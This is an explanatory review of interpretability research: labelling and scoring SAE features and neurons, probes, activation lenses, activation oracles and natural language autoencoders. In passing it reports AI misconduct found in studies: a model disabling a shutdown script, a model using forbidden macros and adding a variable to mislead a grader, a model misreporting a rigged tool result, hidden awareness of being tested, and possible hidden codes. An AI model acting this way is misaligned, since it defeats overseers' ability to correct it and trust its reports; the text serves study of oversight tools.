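The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, they got precise labels that didn't cover its weaker activations. When they sampled evenly across all activation strengths, some labels became too broad to mean much. The choice of excerpts also affects grading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored much lower on randomly chosen excerpts than on a mixture that included the strongest ones, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

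Later pipelines also try several labels per unit. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated labels from different subsets of the excerpts, kept the highest-scoring ones, and used them to train a small model to write labels.

### How to score a label

All the common scores ask how well a reader who has only the label can predict where the unit fires. The reader, or scorer, is a language model. In simulation scoring it predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values, from −1 to 1. Suppose the feature for returning fires like this on one excerpt:

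| | were | forced | to | retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Prediction from a good label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Prediction from a label about force | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first prediction has a correlation of 0.97 with the real values and the second −0.09.

In detection scoring, the scorer only has to say whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. This is a much more lenient test, and a scorer using either label in the table would get this excerpt right. Suppose the feature also fires on "want to quickly circle back" and "the term 'regression' was", but not on "frozen pizzas, snacks", "baritone Christopher Dylan" or "except for students entering". A scorer with the label about prepositions and verbs of movement might say that the feature fires on the excerpts about the retreat, circling back and students entering, but not on the other three. It would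 then be right on four of the six excerpts, a score of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its two mistakes show that the label is too broad, because it covers any movement, and also too narrow, because it leaves out nouns such as "regression".

Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right token. The scorer sees excerpts with a token marked, such as "were forced to **retreat**" or "were **forced** to retreat", and judges whether the marking is correct. Fuzzing scores agree with simulation scores more closely than the other low-compute scores do. A label that names the right word but omits necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

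Scores are hard to compare between studies. Some studies report detection as the share of correct answers, and others, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), report it as an AUROC. A simulation score of 0.5 indicates a moderate correlation rather than chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores.

Most tests also use roughly equal numbers of excerpts where the unit fires and where it doesn't. In ordinary text, features fire much less often. If a feature fires in one excerpt out of 10,000, a scorer that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would raise about 500 false alarms for each true case. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean the label would be a usable detector.

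*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary models with one built so that only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 100 random neurons, then used the label to classify 20 new excerpts, half of which activated the neuron. The average score was 0.866 for the sparse model, 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, and 0.565 for the smallest ordinary model. The improvement therefore came mainly from sparsity rather than from having more neurons.

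Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, but its label scored only 0.6 on detection because no simple description covers the texts where it fires. They therefore proposed intervention scoring. The subject model writes one text normally and another with the feature turned up, and the scorer judges how likely the label *z* is after reading each:

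score = average of [log *p*(*z* | altered text) − log *p*(*z* | normal text)]

A useful label should seem more likely given the altered text. The comparison has to keep the strength of the change to the model fixed, because a strong enough change makes the model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe.

### High scores from networks that learned nothing

A high-scoring label may not mean that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and ran the labelling pipeline on 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the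 fuzzing scores from the random and trained versions overlapped.

A random network can produce well-labelled features because it still treats each token consistently. Each word gets its own random vector, the layers scramble that vector, and an SAE can learn to recognise the scrambled version. The label "fires on the word 'Tuesday'" would then be correct and score well. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

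The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models the features kept activating on only one or a few tokens.

The result is weaker for small models. The trained and random versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia differed more, and earlier work with a one-layer transformer had found a clear difference. SAEs trained on chess games also find much more in trained networks than in random ones, possibly because useful chess concepts, unlike words, are often not rare. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful but recommend always comparing against a random network. Their experiment used SAEs, but the reasoning applies to any unit, since a neuron that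 fires on a single word is also easy to label.

### SAEs against linear probes

Researchers can also judge SAEs by testing them on a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected an ordinary linear probe to do better on familiar data because it uses every number in the activation. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

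They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including two jailbreaks that the training set lacked. Some test prompts contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as an instruction to put the text in capitals. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, and no single SAE feature matched it. Probes with five or more features came close on familiar data but transferred less well than the linear probe, although they had been predicted to transfer better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the linear probe.

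SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which made the test harder for SAEs because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well. They also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes in difficult conditions, such as when labels are scarce or wrong.

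Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that the DeepMind experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make probes with few features generalise better, and that a fairer test would have a person read the feature labels and decide which features the classifier may use. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender, found the SAE features for gender, and removed them. They didn't need examples that separated gender from occupation, which a linear probe would have required. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the problem was easier than it had seemed.

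A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. The team was also pessimistic because of failures in other tasks and known faults such as composition and absorption.

Another reader of the post suggested that the test's design favoured the probe. A linear probe learns harmful intent as the people who labelled the data define it, whereas a good SAE should learn the model's own version, which may be slightly different. An SAE feature could therefore score worse than the probe even though it described the model better. The reader proposed testing instead whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. This seems the strongest of the defences, though it gives no reason to think that existing SAEs would pass such a test.

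The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. For a concept that a researcher can name and collect examples of, a probe takes fewer resources and usually works better, as AxBench also found. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits them with helping to uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and with finding that models have features that indicate whether they know facts about a person or thing. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described SAEs as a valuable tool and reported work on a new variety.

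### The case for plain neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata questioned in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* whether anyone needed SAEs at all. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, but had earlier started the 2023 labelling project at OpenAI, which found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he now estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main function, though many of these also have minor, related ones. Around 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

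Much of the essay is about the examples that first persuaded researchers that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. They came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one has several.

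He instead explains most neurons that still seem to do several things by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern, then also to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two triggers that seem unrelated. Similarly, InceptionV1's most famous example, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, detected a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

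The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, labelling tools and standards, so the rise between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, he puts the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

Recursive generalization also makes the standard easier to meet, because an investigator who is allowed to look for a chain of associations can probably find one between many pairs of concepts. Watching neurons during training, as he did, is a good check, since the intermediate steps should appear in order. One neuron in a small language model activates on both academic citations and Korean text, and it is less clear what chain could connect those.

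The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many neurons matter at any moment in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for every token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

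Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong firing of a neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Defining a neuron's job by these connections is better than defining it by similarity between the texts that activate it, because two texts that look unrelated may trigger the same calculation. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

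Finally, AI agents that could run their own experiments wrote a label for each neuron. A judge model given these labels was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fired. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because knowing only that a neuron concerns the Titanic is enough to reject nearly every random passage. A proper test of that label would require distinguishing passages about the Titanic from passages about other ships.

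In a second, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's label. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Unlike a correlation, this score gives little weight to errors that don't affect the model's output. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

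These findings conflict with earlier ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* concluded that SAE features were much more interpretable than neurons, even after keeping only the most active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, ordinary neurons scored barely better than chance. Newer models, more capable labellers and the focus on strong activations could each explain some of the difference, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

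Work outside Goodfire supports a moderate version of its claim. Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, chose neurons by their labels and effects and used them as detectors without any training examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features have the same weakness, but using neurons requires no extra training. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

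### What a list of labels leaves out

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarised reactions to the essay collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

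The companion paper's measurements weaken Potts's first complaint, but his second still stands, and so does Hilton's. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A label describes when a neuron fires and perhaps its immediate effect. Explaining an answer also requires knowing how thousands of neurons and attention heads combined to produce it, which labels alone don't show.

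The number of parts is a problem in itself. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group of researchers repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number rose about twentyfold. The other families of ordinary, or dense, models followed the same pattern:

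| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

286,000 labels are too many for a person to read to explain one token. A single behaviour may need far fewer, because the test keeps the most active neurons, not the ones that matter to a particular question. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work showed that small sets of neurons can account for specific tasks.

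The group raised two further doubts about Goodfire's choice of model. The 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look selective because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method replaced the model's own router in sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

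testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that applies to SAEs as much as to neurons. Labels describe behaviour on the texts that researchers used to write and test them, while the main reason to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unusual situations. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. If a neuron's label held up on these, that would be much better evidence than high accuracy on ordinary web text.

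### Two laboratories change their plans

These disputes affect what researchers work on. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, calls this way of judging progress a mistake. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so a smaller error was hard to interpret. The team stopped prioritizing SAEs and gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal.

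The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine the activations.

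One commenter objected that important discoveries are hard to plan this way and often come from curiosity, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field should do. It still expects the field to do too much, because many researchers enjoy that kind of work most.

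Goodfire's results bear on the first half of this reasoning, because if neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study a network in detail without first building a good SAE. Reverse-engineering would then be less remote than it looked in 2025. Neel Nanda, the first author of DeepMind's post, told *MIT Technology Review* that Cammarata's work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture. OpenAI seems to have been more impressed. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

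Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, after both Goodfire publications had appeared, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

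Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's. Reading the model's written reasoning was enough in the shutdown investigation, but Lindsey expects this to work less often because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was thinking when it acted.

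An investigator with that question may need only a readable account of a few activations at the moment of the decision, rather than a label for every neuron. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) are meant to provide such an account.

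## Translating activations into words

Natural language autoencoders write several sentences about a single activation. Simpler tools give only a list of words or an answer to the researcher's question. A tool that can express more is more useful to an investigator, but its output can also contain more fabricated details.

### Reading an activation as a list of words

The logit lens needs nothing beyond the model itself. It takes *W*, the matrix that normally produces the token scores after the last layer, and applies it to the residual-stream vector *h* from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between:

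logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before *W*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the lens's reading of the activation. For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher could apply the lens after every layer at the final "to" and see at which layer "Mary" becomes the most probable token.

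The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Suppose an early layer stores "France" along (1, 0), while the last layer stores it along (0, 1). The dot product of the two directions is zero, so the lens misses the concept. In the early layers of real models, the top tokens the lens produces often make no sense.

The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A tiny change to an activation at one layer and position shifts the model's final vectors at that position and at all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, converts the first change into the second. The researchers computed this matrix for many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts and took the average:

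*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Without *J*, this is the logit lens. In the two-number example, *J* would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "France" would appear in the reading. Averaging is necessary because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to output a word with the word's particular use in that prompt.

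In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt to count to five and introspect deeply, and it wrote only the numbers. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness".

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an independent review that Anthropic requested, Neel Nanda explains why such words should be there. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including his sport, before they are needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly come later, and the Jacobian lens counts effects on later words. Versions restricted to the next word did only slightly better than the logit lens on the Anthropic paper's tests. Nanda also compares the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which uses regression to predict the final vector from an earlier one.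 The regression picks up associations that the model will only compute later, so its output includes more than the activation contains.

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. Many models split numbers into digits, so no single token represents an intermediate result of twenty-two. The lens's readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, and recommends it for generating hypotheses. A reader of the review tried the lens as a detector on a model that silently follows hints. It scored 0.746 and word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required in advance. The lens didn't detect hidden hint-following in control inputs that had none.

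The J-lens may also work only on some models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested, whether the J-lens was fitted on 30 sequences or 150. The original J-lens was fitted on 1,000 sequences, and GPT-2 is much smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so either the smaller sample or the smaller model could explain the failure.

In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version from its fellowship programme. The original method gives every position equal weight, even though some positions produce very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the derivatives pass back through the network and filters out spurious tokens. The lens still uses one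 matrix per layer. On Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### Asking questions about an activation

A list of tokens cannot express a relation, such as who is deceiving whom, but a language model's written answer can. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

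Correct answers for training the decoder are hard to get because nobody knows everything an activation contains. Pan and colleagues therefore put known information into the activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model some attribute, along with a question about that attribute and its answer. One control prompt asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers save activations from the conversation that follows and train the decoder to use them to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

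Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on more varied data so that they could handle unfamiliar questions. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

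The double bars stand for a vector's length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so that activations from different layers have comparable strength.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions, as in *LatentQA*. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This task requires no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

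The most informative test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with secret encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, and the prompts didn't contain the secret word, so it must have got the word from the activations.

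Oracles can still answer without using the activation, because the question itself suggests what kind of answer would be plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names.

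An oracle can also answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation, which researchers call text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to prevent this with different training questions. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The question has to be hard to answer from the words of the first half, but plausibly answerable from its activations. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a secret is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

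### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA has to describe whatever an activation contains, without a question to guide it. Training rewards it for descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activation.

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It takes only the explanation as input and produces a vector from its state at the last token.

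An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and saved the activation at the last token. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about another model's processing, and the team acknowledges that they introduce unknown biases.

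The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. For each activation *h*, it writes several explanations, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector *ĥ*. The reward is −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the negative of the squared error. If three explanations of one activation give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same explanations to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start version, which helps the text stay readable.

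Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the squared error is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance may include details that matter to an investigator.

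### Three cases with independent checks

In the first case, which concerns planning in poetry, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended that line with "rabbit".

To test whether the plan affected the rhyme, the team edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors as a steering vector, which they added at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

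The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token of the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model gave more odd numbers than with a random vector, even though the edit didn't mention any numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

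Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned others. The team suspected that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This confirmed their suspicion more directly than further reading of activations could, though it didn't confirm every detail of the explanations.

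In the third case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, which the team interprets as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of SAE features on an answer, also showed the precomputed answer outweighing the tool's result. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but not the team's interpretation that the model registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

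### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

NLAs are most useful when a model's written output omits something. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros that its instructions forbade and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a judge model look for references to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

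Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude for coding, both of which were about designing evaluations. Treating that 4% as a rough noise level, the team found awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model had expressed none.

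Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test, so the team changed conditions that ought to affect the belief:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and found more awareness in the evaluations.
- They added or subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness while the model answered. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
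- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. Awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the input text, so an NLA that only recognised test-like text would give the same pattern, whether or not the model had inferred that it was being tested. Steering changes the activations directly, so it is better evidence that the NLA reads them. But the steering vector came from prompts that openly state that the model is being tested, and the activations may differ when the model infers this without being told.

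The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't show how often or how strongly the model believes it is in a test. They also depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the method would wrongly flag about 10% of transcripts using 10 tokens per transcript and about 40% using 50. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them. Even the explanations for tokens near the written suspicion didn't mention it, and the team could not explain why.

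Reading more tokens takes a lot of compute, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. The team considers it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training is also compute-intensive. The reinforcement learning stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This helped detect passages where a model was making up facts, because the signal is present throughout the passage. It worsened results for the Taboo models, because the secret word mostly shows up at the start of the model's reply and averaging dilutes it.

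Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs over asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation and a deceptive model might lie. They add that probes might also avoid both problems.

### False statements in the explanations

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the text the model has read. One explanation in the poetry case quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Readers can easily catch these errors by checking the text, but no one can check claims about the model's thinking this way, and those claims may be just as unreliable.

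Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model check the claims that could be verified, and found that broad themes were right more often than details. For a text on Korean history, an explanation might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but name a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give the accuracy for Opus 4.6 as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

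Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The verbalizer describes each activation separately, so a made-up detail is less likely to recur than one that several activations share. The team therefore looks for repeated themes and gives little weight to a detail that appears once. They also deleted claims one at a time and reran the reconstructor. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

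The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a hidden code, which is called steganography. The word order or punctuation of an explanation could then carry information that differs from its meaning in English. To test for this, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each of these changes should destroy a code that depends on the exact wording, yet FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but both edits also remove ordinary information. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, so more training could still produce a code.

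In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but open models look worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. Yet a judge model given the same explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues' measure only compares claims with the text, so a correct statement about what the model is thinking could count as unsupported. That doesn't explain errors like those for a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, where the explanation called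 him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Zhang and Turner tested how true an NLA's descriptions must be for activations to be reconstructed from them. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one normally and one with warm-start summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70. The other reached 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

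Part of the explanation is that Claude still quoted the last words of the text correctly when told to lie. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about those words reached 0.67. False claims can also carry information if they are false in a consistent way. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase meant.

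Training removed text that carried no information. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false statement can help as much as a true one if the verbalizer uses it consistently.

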